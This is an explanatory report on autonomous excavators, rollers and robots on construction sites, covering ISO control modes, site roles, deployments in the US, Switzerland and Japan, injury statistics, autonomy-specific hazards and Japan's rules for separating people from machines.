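# People and autonomous machines on construction sites: supervision, shared workspaces and safety

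## What are autonomous construction machines, and who works with them?

Autonomous construction machines are excavators, rollers, bulldozers, dump trucks and building robots that do some or all of their work with nobody at the controls. Most of the large ones began as ordinary diesel machines, to which a supplier added sensors and a computer that controls the hydraulics. Mining companies have run driverless haul trucks for well over a decade, but driverless machines are newer on construction sites.

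People still work around a construction machine that has no one in its cab. They plan its work, park trucks under its bucket, walk past it, refuel it and stop it when something goes wrong. Their tasks depend on who or what is controlling the machine at that moment. This is often unclear from the trade's terms, because "autonomous", "unmanned" and "operator-free" all cover arrangements that differ a good deal.

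The most careful definitions are in ISO 17757, the international safety standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued it in 2017 and revised it in 2019. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The first edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), bases its definitions on who does the work and who looks after safety while it happens.

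### One excavator under five kinds of control

Picture an excavator digging out a bank of soil and loading it into dump trucks.

In manual mode, an operator sits in the cab, moves the boom, arm, bucket and tracks with levers and pedals, and is responsible for monitoring the surroundings. Monitoring is easy to overlook because a good operator does it in glances between bucketloads, but it is probably the hardest part of the job to replace when no one is in the cab.

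With operator assistance, the operator stays in the seat while software takes over one function. Grade control, for example, holds the bucket to a planned depth, and auto-dig fills the bucket. ISO calls these "function-specific automated features". The operator gives the software limited authority but remains solely responsible for safe operation. The category also includes ordinary features such as antilock brakes.

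Under remote operation, a person drives the excavator from a device that is not on the machine. The digging is no more automated than before, but the information that reaches the driver changes. In The Robot Report's *Gravis Robotics raises $200M for autonomous construction* (2026), Dominic Jud, co-founder of the Swiss retrofit company Gravis Robotics, says that skilled operators read the ground by listening to engine strain and feeling vibration and hydraulic resistance. A remote driver loses all of these cues unless engineers find a way to send them back. In *A Shared-Autonomy Construction Robotic System for Overhead Works*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for a ceiling-drilling robot, using a hand controller that pushes back in proportion to the forces measured in the robot's arm.

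A semi-autonomous excavator works in autonomous mode for part of its cycle, and a person must actively control it for the rest. It might dig, swing and dump by itself, but a person has to drive it along the bank to its next position or take the controls when the cut approaches a buried pipe.

In autonomous mode, the excavator performs all its safety-critical and earth-moving functions for its defined operations without operator interaction, though a person may still give it a destination. An excavator can be autonomous for bulk digging by day and need a driver for everything else. Bedrock Robotics, the San Francisco company whose excavators have worked with empty cabs since August 2026, uses them for clearing, cut and fill, and rough cuts ahead of detailed work. Its chief executive, Boris Sofman, told Construction Dive that the machines run autonomously only in approved conditions and that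 night work was still to come.

The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous is hard to draw in practice because machines get stuck, and ISO counts "any type of exception handling" as operator interaction. Bedrock's chief technology officer, Kevin Peterson, told Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, that an excavator monitors its own progress and will "call home if it gets stuck", after which "there's a process for managing that". The autonomous label fits well enough if that process is a person approving a new plan, but if a person operates the excavator remotely several times a shift, it looks semi-autonomous by ISO's wording. The published accounts do not make clear which of these happens.

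A machine's mode can change during a shift. Fortune (2025) reported that Ryan Luke Johns, Gravis's chief executive, describes letting operators move between autonomy and guided control. From thirty metres away, the excavator looks much the same in all five modes. If the cab is empty, software or someone in an office may be in control, or the driver may be on a break. Human-factors researchers use the term "mode confusion" for a false belief about which mode a machine is in.

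### The people on the site

The word "operator" is ambiguous. ISO uses it for whoever has control of and responsibility for an autonomous machine, wherever that person is, while journalists and companies use "operator-free" to mean that nobody is in the cab. "Supervisor" is a clearer word for the person who watches machines in autonomous mode and can stop them or take over.

A day's work begins with the site manager, who has overall responsibility for the site and its operators. In June 2026 the Swiss builder KIBAG put a driverless excavator to work at a former quarry in Tuggen. According to MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction*, site manager Gabriel Hasler assigned the machine to dig a trench 300 metres long, six metres wide and three metres deep. A site manager in this position plans the work and fits routes, truck movements and neighbouring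 crews around that plan, but does not drive any machines.

Mechanics work closer to the machine than anyone else. They grease, refuel and repair it, and on a retrofitted excavator someone also has to keep the sensors clean and working. ISO's "approach mode" is for people who need to go up to the machine. While it is on, the machine will not move unless someone on board acts. O'Shei (2026), in *Heavy equipment retrofits set to outpace custom hardware*, argues that retrofit kits spread more easily when they act through hydraulic controls that site mechanics already know how to service. That seems right for the hydraulics, but the site depends on the supplier for the computer and its sensors.

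ISO calls the firm that designs, installs and sets up the system the "system integrator". Bedrock advertises a kit that goes onto a contractor's existing excavator within a day, but in August 2026 it was deploying only new machines that it had fitted out and tested at its own headquarters. Peterson expected to be running on partners' equipment by the end of the year. The supplier stays involved long after delivery. *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026) reports that part of the money Bedrock raised in October 2026 will pay for field teams to keep the machines running.

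The supervisor starts the machines, watches them and intervenes. At the Naruse Dam in Japan, supervisors whom the builders call "IT Pilots" work in a control room on the upper floor of an on-site building, according to the Naruse Dam Construction Project. On a compaction job, the supervisor may use a tablet instead of a control room. Bluelight Machines, which makes kits for rollers and haul trucks, told Equipment World that a user draws the work area on the screen and presses "Go", and that a newcomer learns this in about three minutes and the finer details in about a week. Those are the vendor's estimates for learning to start a roller, not for learning when to stop one.

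A remote operator is busier than a supervisor and usually controls only one machine. *A4CSEL* (2023), by the construction company Kajima, reports that each remote driver controls a single machine in Japanese disaster restoration, where unstable ground keeps people away, while one person using Kajima's automated system instructs several from a computer or tablet. Much of the economic case for autonomy depends on one person being able to run several machines.

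Other people work near the machine without operating or supervising it. Truck drivers pull up beside the excavator, wait under the bucket and leave when their trucks are full. In 2025, drivers of ordinary articulated dump trucks did this with Bedrock Robotics' excavators on a factory site in the American Southwest, and the company said the workflow was the same as in manual operation. Water trucks also drive up to damp down dust. Surveyors checking levels, labourers and signallers directing traffic come and go on foot. They may work for firms that have never dealt with the machine's supplier. On a small job one person may fill several of these roles, and the supervisor may well be the excavator's former driver.

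Automation adds roles too. In its roadmap, MLIT's *自動施工の取組について*, Japan's infrastructure ministry (MLIT) plans to train "autonomous construction coordinators" alongside remote operators.

### Situational awareness

All of these people need what researchers call situational awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is around them, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next.

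Suppose a supervisor is watching our excavator fill a truck on a screen when a surveyor appears at the edge, walking towards a marker post. Perception is noticing the surveyor. Understanding is realising that the post stands inside the circle swept by the excavator's rear end. Only anticipation gives the supervisor time to act calmly. It means working out that the truck will be full after two more bucketloads, and that the surveyor will be bending over the post when the excavator swings back to the bank.

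A person's awareness can fail at any of the three levels. Perception fails when dust on a camera hides the surveyor. Comprehension fails when a supervisor sees the surveyor's jacket but has never visited the site and does not know where the post is. Another supervisor may know both but have lost count of the bucketloads, and so be unable to project what comes next. ISO's definition is a little weaker than the three-level version because it covers perception and comprehension but adds only that awareness "could include" a projection of what comes next. Around machines that weigh twenty tonnes or more, people need that projection too.

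The surveyor also needs situational awareness, but has fewer cues than before because there is no driver in the cab who can meet the surveyor's eye and nod.

### Why a site is harder than a factory or a mine

Industrial robots became common in factories, where the floor is flat, the layout stays the same for months and one company controls who comes in. Construction sites, by contrast, are dynamic and unstructured, which *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a key barrier to automating construction labour.

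Autonomous earthmoving machines face a difficulty that self-driving cars don't, because their job is to change the ground they work on. Each pass of an excavator's bucket alters the terrain that the software has to interpret for the next one, as Move The Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) points out. ISO's description of an autonomous machine system includes a digital terrain map, a model of the site's surface, which can be out of date within hours on a busy earthworks site. The places where a person can stand unseen also change as open excavations, spoil heaps and temporary roads appear and disappear.

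Surface mines and construction sites are both rough, open and always changing, but they are organised differently. One company usually runs a mine for years, and it builds the haul roads, controls the gate and can train everyone who enters. A construction site may last eighteen months and hold an earthworks contractor, a pipe-laying crew, surveyors, concrete suppliers and delivery drivers who have never been there before, each with a different employer. ISO drew part of its 2017 text from mining groups, including a Western Australian working group on autonomous machines. Some of the text's central ideas, such as a marked autonomous operating zone with controlled access, are easier to apply where one company controls the whole site.

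This helps explain why autonomy reached some kinds of construction before others. Dams, quarries and remote earthworks got autonomous machines early because they resemble mines. Indoor robots came into use differently, as small machines that work on finished floors.

### Where deployment stands in late 2026

News coverage tends not to distinguish between paid or routine work with nobody at the controls, tests on real sites with a person ready to take over, and demonstrations for an audience. Nearly all the numbers come from companies that sell the machines, or from their customers and investors.

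The clearest commercial case is Bedrock's. The company began with supervised testing, and in November 2025 it announced that its excavators had moved 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) under human supervision on a 130-acre site run by the contractor Sundt Construction. Sundt's project manager told ENR, the American construction weekly, that the whole job came to about 700,000 cubic yards and that Bedrock's machines made up "about 10% of our utilization". According to an undated page from the investor C4 Ventures, more than 40 Bedrock machines are being tested in five US states.

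On August 17, 2026, Bedrock announced that its excavators were working with no one in the cab. The sites are a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt, an earthworks project in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a 1.2-million-cubic-yard job with Zachry Construction. By the company's account, the excavators have done paid work this way since mid-August, without physical barriers around them, and stop if a person or unauthorised object comes too close. The Rundown AI's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* notes that the large volumes describe the size of the projects, and that the early work's scale and duration leave the machines' reliability unresolved. By late October, the contractor Haydon was using the system on a remote Texas site, and Bedrock had signed customers in six more states. Sofman wants a three-figure number of machines in commercial operation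 by 2027.

Autonomous rollers have spread with less publicity. Raczon (2026), in *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites*, reported in late September that three were working on a new runway in Puerto Rico under one supervising operator. Compaction suits automation because a roller drives back and forth over a defined patch and the ground barely changes shape. Dynapac, which sells rollers that can be fitted with Bluelight's kit, says about 75% of Bluelight's installations are for compaction.

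KIBAG's machine in Switzerland is between commercial use and supervised testing. It is a Real-X, a crawler excavator made by the South Korean company Develon and fitted with Gravis's control system. KIBAG has taken delivery, and the trench is real work. It amounts to about 5,400 cubic metres if the sides are vertical, roughly a ninth of what Bedrock's machines moved in the Sundt test. But a technical supervisor watches the excavator, which works on KIBAG's own land, partly because Swiss rules for such machines in public spaces are not yet clear. In Britain, Gravis has run trials with the contractor Taylor Woodrow at Manchester Airport. Johns says Gravis is not aiming for sites without people.

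Japan has the longest record with these machines and, unusually, an official count. The infrastructure ministry, MLIT, reported in *「i-Construction 2.0」の２年目（2025 年度）の取組成果をまとめました* (2026) that autonomous construction was used on nine projects in fiscal 2025, up from four the year before, and remote operation on 41, up from 21. Both figures roughly doubled but remain small. MLIT's *国土交通省の遠隔・自動施工の取組について* adds that autonomous work has spread beyond dams and reached some regional builders.

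Naruse is the most prominent example. According to Báo Xây dựng (2024), the dam is 114.5 metres high, contains 4.85 million cubic metres of material and was due for completion by December 2026. Kajima's system has run driverless machines there as a group. The trade outlet BTW Media counted more than 20, though the number has probably varied with the stage of the work. Another Japanese system, T-iCraft, has loaded, hauled and spread material for an embankment on a real project with no one on the machines, according to its developer's award application to JCMA (2026), an industry association. The developer stresses that it kept the work areas clearly divided. MLIT's *新丸山ダム建設ＤＸ 第４回実証実験* describes a demonstration at the Shin-Maruyama Dam on October 1, 2025, with 84 participants. A cable crane carried concrete to its target by itself, and an excavator fitted with large vibrators compacted the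 concrete under remote and automatic control.

Inside buildings, contractors already use small machines for narrow tasks. Dusty Robotics sells one that marks layouts on floors, Canvas makes one for drywall finishing, and Hilti's Jaibot drills ceilings. Construction Dive's *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (2026) cites a survey by the research firm BuiltWorlds in which robot use at some level grew 45% among contractors in a year, while the group that had only run pilots nearly tripled. Some of the growth therefore comes from contractors trying robots out, and Daniel Ahmoye, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, still calls the field early-stage. Big-D Construction in the United States has gone past the pilot stage. After more than two years of testing robots that run FieldAI's software, it is expanding their use across its projects, according to Robotics & Automation News'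 *Big-D expands construction operations with FieldAI as robotics adoption accelerates*.

Humanoid robots are at the trial stage. In the best-documented trial, Ali Pour and colleagues took a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, onto an active building site, and a seated operator controlled it with a headset and foot pedals. Two people each made ten attempts at two tasks. The robot carried a hand tool about four metres to a bin in every attempt, taking 72 seconds on average, while a person doing it directly took four seconds. It painted a sheet of paper with a roller in 80% of attempts, taking 149 seconds compared with 47 for a person. Most of the painting failures came from a poor grip on the roller, and the motors overheated in long sessions.

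## How do these machines injure people?

A driverless excavator weighs as much as one with a driver, swings as far and blocks the view of as much ground. Driverless machines are still rare on construction sites, so this section starts with the injury record of machines with drivers.

### Deaths around machines with a driver

Construction was the deadliest private industry in the United States in 2024. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,034 deaths, down from 1,075 the year before. Construction Dive's breakdown attributes 389 of them to falls, 244 to transportation and 161 to "contact incidents". None of these categories separates out deaths caused by construction machinery. When a machine hits and kills someone, the death can be counted under transportation, which also includes highway crashes, or under contact incidents, which also include falling objects and collapsing trenches.

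More detailed figures are published for all industries combined. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026), vehicles killed 369 workers on foot that year, 19% more than in 2023, and running equipment killed 213. The Bureau's fuller table, *Fatal occupational injuries by event or exposure*, shows that 158 of the 369 deaths happened away from any road. Of the 213, rolling vehicles or machinery killed 75, and another 44 people died during maintenance, cleaning or testing. Those 44 deaths are especially relevant here because people approach a driverless machine when it stops unexpectedly.

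The best count of deaths on foot in construction alone comes from the *Data Bulletin* of CPWR, the US Center for Construction Research and Training, as reported in Roads & Bridges, *Transportation incidents remain leading cause of construction worker fatalities* (2026). Vehicles and mobile equipment killed 65 construction workers on foot in 2023, down from 87 in 2012. The 2023 figure is about 6% of that year's construction deaths and includes people hit by passing motorists. Highway vehicles, which probably include many dump trucks, were involved in more than nine in ten of the vehicle-related deaths.

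British figures are smaller and leave out crashes on public roads, so they don't compare directly with the American ones. *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026), from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, reports 25 construction deaths in the year to March 2026, compared with a five-year average of 37 a year. Falls caused 12 of the 25, according to Clark's *Construction deaths halve in two years*, which leaves 13 for moving vehicles, moving objects and everything else. With numbers this small, a few accidents more or less can noticeably change the figures.

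*A Study on Safety Assurance in Construction Machinery Installation* (Moteki, Yamaguchi and Yuta, 2023) reviewed Japanese accident data and found that in about 70% of the deaths and longer injuries that machinery caused in road construction in 2017, the machine had crushed, entangled or struck someone. Japan's labour ministry recorded 214 construction deaths from all causes in 2025, which was 31% of all deaths at work in the country and down from 232.

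### Reversing, slewing and blind ground

An excavator's driver sits beside the boom, which hides much of one side, and the engine housing hides the ground behind. When the upper body slews, or rotates, to dump a load, the counterweight at the back can swing out beyond the tracks. It can crush a worker standing between it and a wall or a parked truck.

Moteki and colleagues note that excavators are often involved in deaths from crushing and striking. They think the contact probably happens while the machine is reversing or slewing, but they give no percentage.

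There are better figures on reversing, though they come from roadworks. SafetyWorks Maine's *Worker Fatalities at Road Construction Sites* attributes two in ten worker deaths on these sites to reversing vehicles and two in ten to dump trucks. The two groups presumably overlap, and some of the data go back to 2011–2017. By contrast, *On the Road to Improving Work Zone Safety*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals, attributes 67% of 2022 work-zone deaths among people on foot to vehicles moving forwards.

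These figures are closer than they look. SafetyWorks Maine puts deaths from being hit by a vehicle at 47% of the total, so reversing vehicles would cause roughly four in ten of those deaths. On the ASSP figure, reversing causes at most a third, but that figure also includes members of the public. On either figure, rear cameras and reversing alarms address a minority of the deaths.

People on foot hit by a vehicle made up 60% of worker deaths at US road construction sites in 2023, according to the Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse's *Worker Fatalities and Injuries at Road Construction Sites*. The clearinghouse adds that nobody knows how many of them were hit by motorists and how many by construction vehicles, or what the workers were doing at the time. The difference matters because a driverless roller cannot stop a motorist from driving through the cones.

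### Who is still at risk when the cab is empty

Moteki and colleagues sort machine accidents in civil engineering into five kinds and list who can get hurt in each. The right-hand column below lists who can still get hurt when the machine has no driver.

| What happens | People at risk with a driver aboard | People at risk with the cab empty |
|---|---|---|
| The machine hits a structure | Driver | No one on board |
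| The machine overturns or slides on soft or steep ground | Driver | No one on board |
| The machine crushes or strikes someone on foot | Ground workers | Ground workers |
| The machine moves wrongly during a joint task, such as lifting a pipe | Ground workers | Ground workers |
| The machine runs away after a fault | Driver and ground workers | Ground workers |

An empty cab almost completely removes the first two risks to people. Across all US industries, vehicles overturning off the road killed 98 people in 2024. In construction, the CPWR figures for 2023 include 26 deaths from "nonroadway incidents", which are overturns and similar accidents that kill people in vehicles away from public roads. In the same year, 65 construction workers were killed while on foot. The comparison is rough, since some drivers die in other ways and motorists killed some of the 65. Still, the figures suggest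 that an empty cab directly prevents fewer deaths than occur among people outside it.

Removing the driver does not by itself protect a surveyor standing behind the machine's counterweight. Ground workers are safer only if the machine detects them better than a driver would, moves more predictably, or works where they don't go. Each of these depends on engineering or site planning, and a contractor could adopt some of them with a driver still in the cab.

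Taking drivers out of the cab can also expose them to other hazards. The operator of a remote-controlled demolition machine usually stands within a few metres of its moving arm, with the controls strapped to the body and no steel cab for protection. *Artificial intelligence-based vehicular automation fitted to excavators to automate trenching*, published by EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes a less obvious change of this kind. It draws on interviews with staff at an American start-up that sells autonomy kits for excavators. When a contractor uses the kit at full autonomy, the operator spends more of the day on jobs such as installing shoring (the supports that stop a trench from collapsing), ramps and drainage.

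Those jobs put the former driver on foot, beside or inside a trench, with the excavator working nearby. Trench and excavation collapses killed 18 American workers in 2024. Whether the former driver is safer overall depends on how long the shoring takes, how far away the machine is and whether someone would have had to do the same work anyway.

### What goes with the driver

Drivers get tired, look at their phones, misjudge distances and sometimes fall ill at the controls. Moteki and colleagues attribute many machine accidents to errors of perception or judgement by operators and workers, and expect automatic control to prevent the accidents operators cause. The start-up in EU-OSHA's study says its excavator is not necessarily faster than a skilled operator, but doesn't tire or lose concentration.

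Several remote drivers often share a control room, so a colleague may notice a mistake or take over if someone collapses, whereas a driver alone in a cab has no such backup.

People still make decisions that the machine carries out. Someone draws the trench on a screen, sets the limits of the work area and tells the other crews about it. A driver who misreads a plan may catch the error at the first bucketload, when the ground looks wrong, but an autonomous machine given a wrong boundary will dig to it every time until someone notices.

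The larger loss is in communication between the operator and the workers nearby. Moteki and colleagues describe a crew laying pipe while an excavator holds the pipe over the trench. A slinger attaches and steadies the load, a signaller directs the movement, and both have to stand close to the machine to do their jobs. The operator watches their hands and faces, waits if one of them hesitates, and lowers the pipe a little at a time. Much of this never appears in a method statement. Moteki and colleagues argue that many accidents begin when the operator and the worker understand the situation differently, and a glance is an easy way to discover the difference.

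Drivers also notice things nobody told them to look for, such as a shouting signaller, a crew crowding round a hole or a load hanging oddly. Each is a reason to stop, even if it isn't an obstacle. EU-OSHA notes that a skilled operator can also feel the resistance of a buried water pipe that an excavator's own equipment might miss. The start-up still expects contractors to use manual mode on crowded city sites.

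A remote driver can still use some of this judgement, but the cameras may not show the whole area around the machine, and the radio link adds a short delay. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 70 centimetres in half a second, enough to move from beside a track to in front of it.

### Hazards that come with autonomy

Moteki and colleagues draw on a 2020 white paper from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, for the idea that safety problems start with departures from normal operation. Such departures happen several times a day on a construction site. Engineers expect the hazards below because of how these machines work, but accident statistics have no category for most of them, so they are hard to count.

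**Unexpected restart.** The excavator in EU-OSHA's study detects a person in its safety zone in less than a second and pauses "until it is safe to resume". Suppose a labourer walks in to collect a tool, the machine stops, and the labourer crouches behind a heap of spoil, out of the cameras' view. The software may then register the zone as empty and restart the machine, whereas a driver who had seen the labourer walk in would wait for them to walk out. This is one reason to design some stops so that a person must release the machine before it moves again.

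**Departure from the planned area.** Contractors confine many autonomous machines with a geofence, a boundary defined by coordinates in software. It fails if the coordinates are wrong, if the machine miscalculates its own position or if it slides down a wet slope after the software has told it to stop. A crew that has moved ten metres since the planner set the geofence that morning may also now be working inside it. Moteki and colleagues also describe runaways, in which a fault in the program, the control system or the communications equipment leaves a machine moving with nobody able to control it. They therefore suggest physical fences at the edge of the area and an emergency stop that does not depend on the control system.

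**Loss of the radio link.** A remote driver's video may freeze while the machine is swinging. Most designs would then stop the machine, which is probably enough for a roller on flat ground. But if an excavator is holding a pipe above a crew, a sudden stop can set the pipe swinging and leave it hanging over them. The same failure can also disable a wireless stop button if the button uses the same network and the machine isn't designed to stop when it loses the button's signal.

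**Mode confusion** occurs when someone misjudges which mode a machine is in. The kit that EU-OSHA studied lets an operator switch between autonomous, remote and manual control, from inside the excavator or from elsewhere. Lights on the machine show its status. A mechanic who sees a still excavator with an empty cab might reasonably think it is off when it is waiting for a truck. A driver whose truck has been loaded by software all morning may expect the excavator to stop for anyone, even though an operator has just taken manual control to finish a corner.

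Even people who know that a machine is autonomous can be wrong about what it will do next. In 2014, at an iron ore mine in Western Australia, a driverless haul truck turned across the path of a water cart, and the two collided. The state's mines regulator published a notice about the accident. The water cart's driver, who survived, had not known that the truck was about to turn. Drivers of ordinary trucks also make unexpected turns, but the person coming the other way can sometimes see them slow down, signal or look. A mine operator can give every vehicle a screen that displays the trucks' routes. That would be harder on a construction site where a new delivery driver arrives every hour.

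**People entering to clear a fault.** Autonomous machines stop when there is mud on a lens, when they can't classify a boulder or when they lose their position signal, and someone then walks up to check. The risk resembles the one behind the 44 American deaths during maintenance, cleaning and testing, but here the fault may be the only thing keeping the machine still. Wiping the lens could restart the machine while the person is beside it, with no driver in the cab to know they are there.

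False alarms make this worse. If an excavator halts twenty times in a shift, people have twenty reasons to walk into its working area, and they will probably do it less carefully by the end of the day. A high count of emergency stops can therefore reflect a cautious machine, more danger to people, or both.

### Does autonomy make sites safer?

The case for autonomy as a safety measure starts from the principle that removing a hazard is better than asking people to be careful around it. Kleiner (2026), in *Hazard prevention isn’t enough. Construction must automate and eliminate danger*, applies this principle to construction and calls some existing safety systems "so risky that they are bound to eventually fail". Automating a roller that works along the edge of an embankment removes the hazard to its driver, but the roller is still a hazard to a person setting out pegs at the bottom.

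Moteki and colleagues (2023) reach nearly the opposite conclusion for sites where people and machines mix. They wrote that automation generally reduces safety there because machines could not reliably recognise nearby workers or cope with events outside their plan. The technology has since improved, and Bedrock reports that its excavators stop for people while working without barriers around them. That weakens the claim that detecting people is unrealistic, but we can't tell from it how often detection fails or what happens in unplanned situations.

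Supporters often cite construction's death toll, but the figure usually includes many deaths unrelated to the machine in question. For example, the EU-OSHA study lists among the motives for buying the trenching kit that 48% of American deaths at work in 2020 were in two occupational groups, transportation and material moving, and construction and extraction. An autonomous trencher would have saved almost none of those people, because about a third of them drove heavy trucks or tractor-trailers, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for that year, and many others fell from roofs and ladders.

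Autonomy could also raise the number of accidents while making each hour of work safer. The start-up advertises that its excavator can dig without breaks. If a machine runs for sixteen hours instead of eight and the same number of people work near it throughout, the risk per hour has to halve for the number of injuries to stay the same.

Comparing injuries across sites can also mislead. Contractors have put the first driverless excavators on large earthworks, where few people walk about, and Moteki and colleagues recommend keeping unmanned machines apart from workers for now. If such a site goes a year without an injury, that is partly because of the separation, and an ordinary excavator with the same empty space around it might have done as well. A fair test would compare autonomous and ordinary machines on the same kind of job, with similar numbers of people on foot.

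### What an injury rate would require

A rate needs a count of injuries on top and a measure of exposure underneath. The CPWR figures are a good illustration of why the bottom half matters. Between 2012 and 2023, the number of construction workers who died in transportation incidents fell by only 4%, from 266 to 256, while the rate fell by 30%, from 3.0 to 2.1 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers. The difference is employment growth. (Roads & Bridges prints the rates as per 10,000, but CPWR calculates fatal rates per 100,000.)

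Deaths of workers on foot are so rare that it would take a long time to prove anything from deaths alone. The same figures imply about 12 million full-time workers, so 65 such deaths a year come to roughly 0.5 per 100,000 workers. At 2,000 hours a year per full-time worker, that is about one death for every 375 million hours worked.

A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has not occurred in *n* hours, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that autonomous machines kill people on foot less often than the industry average, we would need about 1.1 billion hours of work around them without a death. If 300 machines each ran 2,000 hours a year with five people nearby, they would produce 3 million person-hours annually, and reaching that total would take around 375 years.

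That figure is too pessimistic, because the average includes electricians and plasterers who never go near an excavator. If people who work beside machines face ten times the average risk, the answer drops to about 37 years. The multiplier of ten is a guess, and a better estimate would need the missing exposure data. At a hundred times the average risk, the answer would be under four years. But counting deaths in a fleet of a few hundred machines cannot settle the question quickly.

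Counting non-fatal injuries would give an answer sooner. HSE's *Construction statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) estimates that 50,000 construction workers a year sustain one, more than a thousand for every death. But HSE warns that employers' reports miss a substantial share of these injuries, especially among the self-employed, who account for 46% of British construction deaths over the past five years. A vendor that counted only injuries to its own staff and the contractor's employees could miss the people most likely to get hurt.

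A usable record would give the hours each machine spent in autonomous, remote and manual mode, and the hours people spent within its reach, whoever employed them. It would also include near misses, entries into the working area, failures to stop and the reason for each intervention, using definitions fixed before counting began. A comparison with ordinary machines would require the same records for those doing similar work.

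Bedrock has announced how much soil it has moved and how many projects it has worked on, but neither figure shows how many people were nearby. The start-up told EU-OSHA that it had received no reports of trouble serious enough to need major intervention, but its statement gives no operating hours or definition of "major". Official tables in the United States and Britain sort deaths by the kind of event, such as a fall or a moving vehicle, and not by who or what was controlling the machine. These figures therefore can't show whether autonomy has raised or lowered injury rates on construction sites.

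Some of the missing data may already exist. The trenching system tracks its own activity, uses software to look for pedestrians in video of its surroundings, and displays a notice each time it identifies one. A supplier that kept those detections and matched them with working hours and the site's injury records would have most of the data needed to calculate an injury rate.

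## Should people and machines share the same ground?

Injury records don't yet show whether people are safer well away from driverless machines or working among them. Contractors have to choose without that evidence, and those in Japan and the United States have chosen differently.

In December 2025, three Japanese trade bodies gave evidence to a labour ministry expert panel on safety measures for unmanned machines. The Japan Construction Equipment Manufacturers Association said that a machine cannot fully prevent contact with people on its own, so contractors have to set up unmanned areas and strictly keep people out of them. The Japan Construction Machinery and Construction Association said that the industry intends to separate machines from people in both autonomous and remote operation.

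Bedrock Robotics' excavators, by contrast, have no physical barriers around them. The company's chief technology officer, Kevin Peterson, told Oitzman that they "operate around people; water trucks drive up, and the machine has to react".

### The case for keeping people out

A fence protects a labourer without having to detect them. A sensor must pick the labourer out through dust, behind a spoil heap or crouching over a dropped tool, while a fence works equally well in all of these cases. A site manager can also check a fence by walking along it, but nobody on site can inspect an excavator's software so directly.

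Distance also protects people when the machine itself fails. If the controller has failed, even perfect detection of a person behind the counterweight won't stop the swing. MLIT's 2023 guideline for field tests addresses this case. When a machine leaves its working area, either a sensor detects this and stops it, or a supervisor notices and presses a button. Both take time, and neither would save someone standing right at the edge. The guideline therefore puts an empty strip outside the working area to give the machine room to stop.

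Uncertainty about liability is another reason to keep people and machines apart. The Japan Federation of Construction Contractors told the labour ministry's panel that nobody is sure who is liable when an unmanned machine does something unexpected and causes damage. For now, its members test the machines in places where people don't go.

Separation also benefits its advocates. It leaves most of the safety work to the contractor and less to the manufacturer. JCMA warned that equipping machines in advance for every conceivable situation would raise costs and stall development. It also asked the government to drop some existing duties inside unmanned areas, such as posting a guide. The bodies that call detection insufficient would have to pay to improve it, though none of this makes their argument wrong.

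### The case for sharing it

Some jobs require people to work next to the machine. A crew can't lay a pipe from behind a fence while the excavator lowers it, so a site that bans people from the area around an autonomous excavator has to use a driver for such work or leave the excavator idle.

Fencing also adds labour when the work moves. A square zone 50 metres on a side, one of the sizes that testers chose for MLIT's field tests in 2023, has 200 metres of boundary. If the dig advances 25 metres a day and the zone follows, the crew has to take up and rebuild 100 metres of fence every day, or about 29 panels if each is 3.5 metres long. If two people working together need three minutes per panel, they each spend nearly an hour and a half a day on it, which adds up to about 725 hours of labour over 250 shifts. That is more than a third of a full-time job, and it offsets part of the driver's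 wages that the machine is supposed to save.

The panel length and the three minutes are guesses. A contractor could instead fence a bigger area once and leave it, but that would shut other crews out for longer, which is fine on a dam but a problem on a tight site. Light panels can keep people out, but they can't stop a large machine, as MLIT pointed out about weak fences in its guideline. Concrete blocks might hold one back, but the crew would need another machine to move them each day.

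The contractors' federation told the panel that when several unmanned machines work together, crews halt all of them before anyone enters to deal with a fault. If fourteen machines stand still for a quarter of an hour so that a mechanic can wipe one lens, the site loses three and a half machine-hours. A foreman who has had to do this three times in a morning will be tempted to send someone in without halting anything. That person would have some protection if the machines could detect people, but none if they relied entirely on the zone being empty.

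The panel heard that some industries keep people and machines apart and others let them share the same ground. Automated container ports keep people out. Japanese factories have used driverless carriers for about sixty years, and the standard for these carriers requires them to detect people. Japan's agricultural research organisation said that fields and their surroundings vary widely and farmers can't easily close off a field, so safety measures for farm robots have to allow for people and robots being in the same place.

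A dam site in the mountains is much like a port in this respect. A housing site with deliveries all day is closer to a farm, though its machines are heavier than most tractors and its ground is worse than a factory floor. Bedrock has not published how often its excavators fail to stop for someone, which weakens its position.

### How Japan divides a site

Japan's infrastructure ministry decided early on not to mix. In its first plans for autonomous construction, MLIT proposed to start with simple jobs in mountain areas that the public can't enter and to move on to complicated sites later. In March 2024 it issued MLIT's *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0* (2024), or "Safety Rules for Automated Construction". The rules are a reference for contractors, who may substitute other measures if these reduce risk equally well. They divide the ground like this:

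| Area | Autonomous machines | Machines and trucks with a driver aboard | People on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned area | Work here | Stay out | Stay out |
| Restricted buffer around it | Enter only if something goes wrong | Stay out | Stay out |
| Relay area at the boundary | Load or unload trucks | Enter briefly, and the driver stays in the cab | Stay out |
| Manned area | Stay out | Work here | Work here |

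The buffer has to be wide enough to contain a machine that moves unexpectedly, so its width depends on how fast the machine travels and how quickly it stops. A contractor can leave the buffer out where a strong fence, an obstacle or the terrain would physically stop the machine. A site can therefore pay for a solid barrier instead of giving up ground to a buffer.

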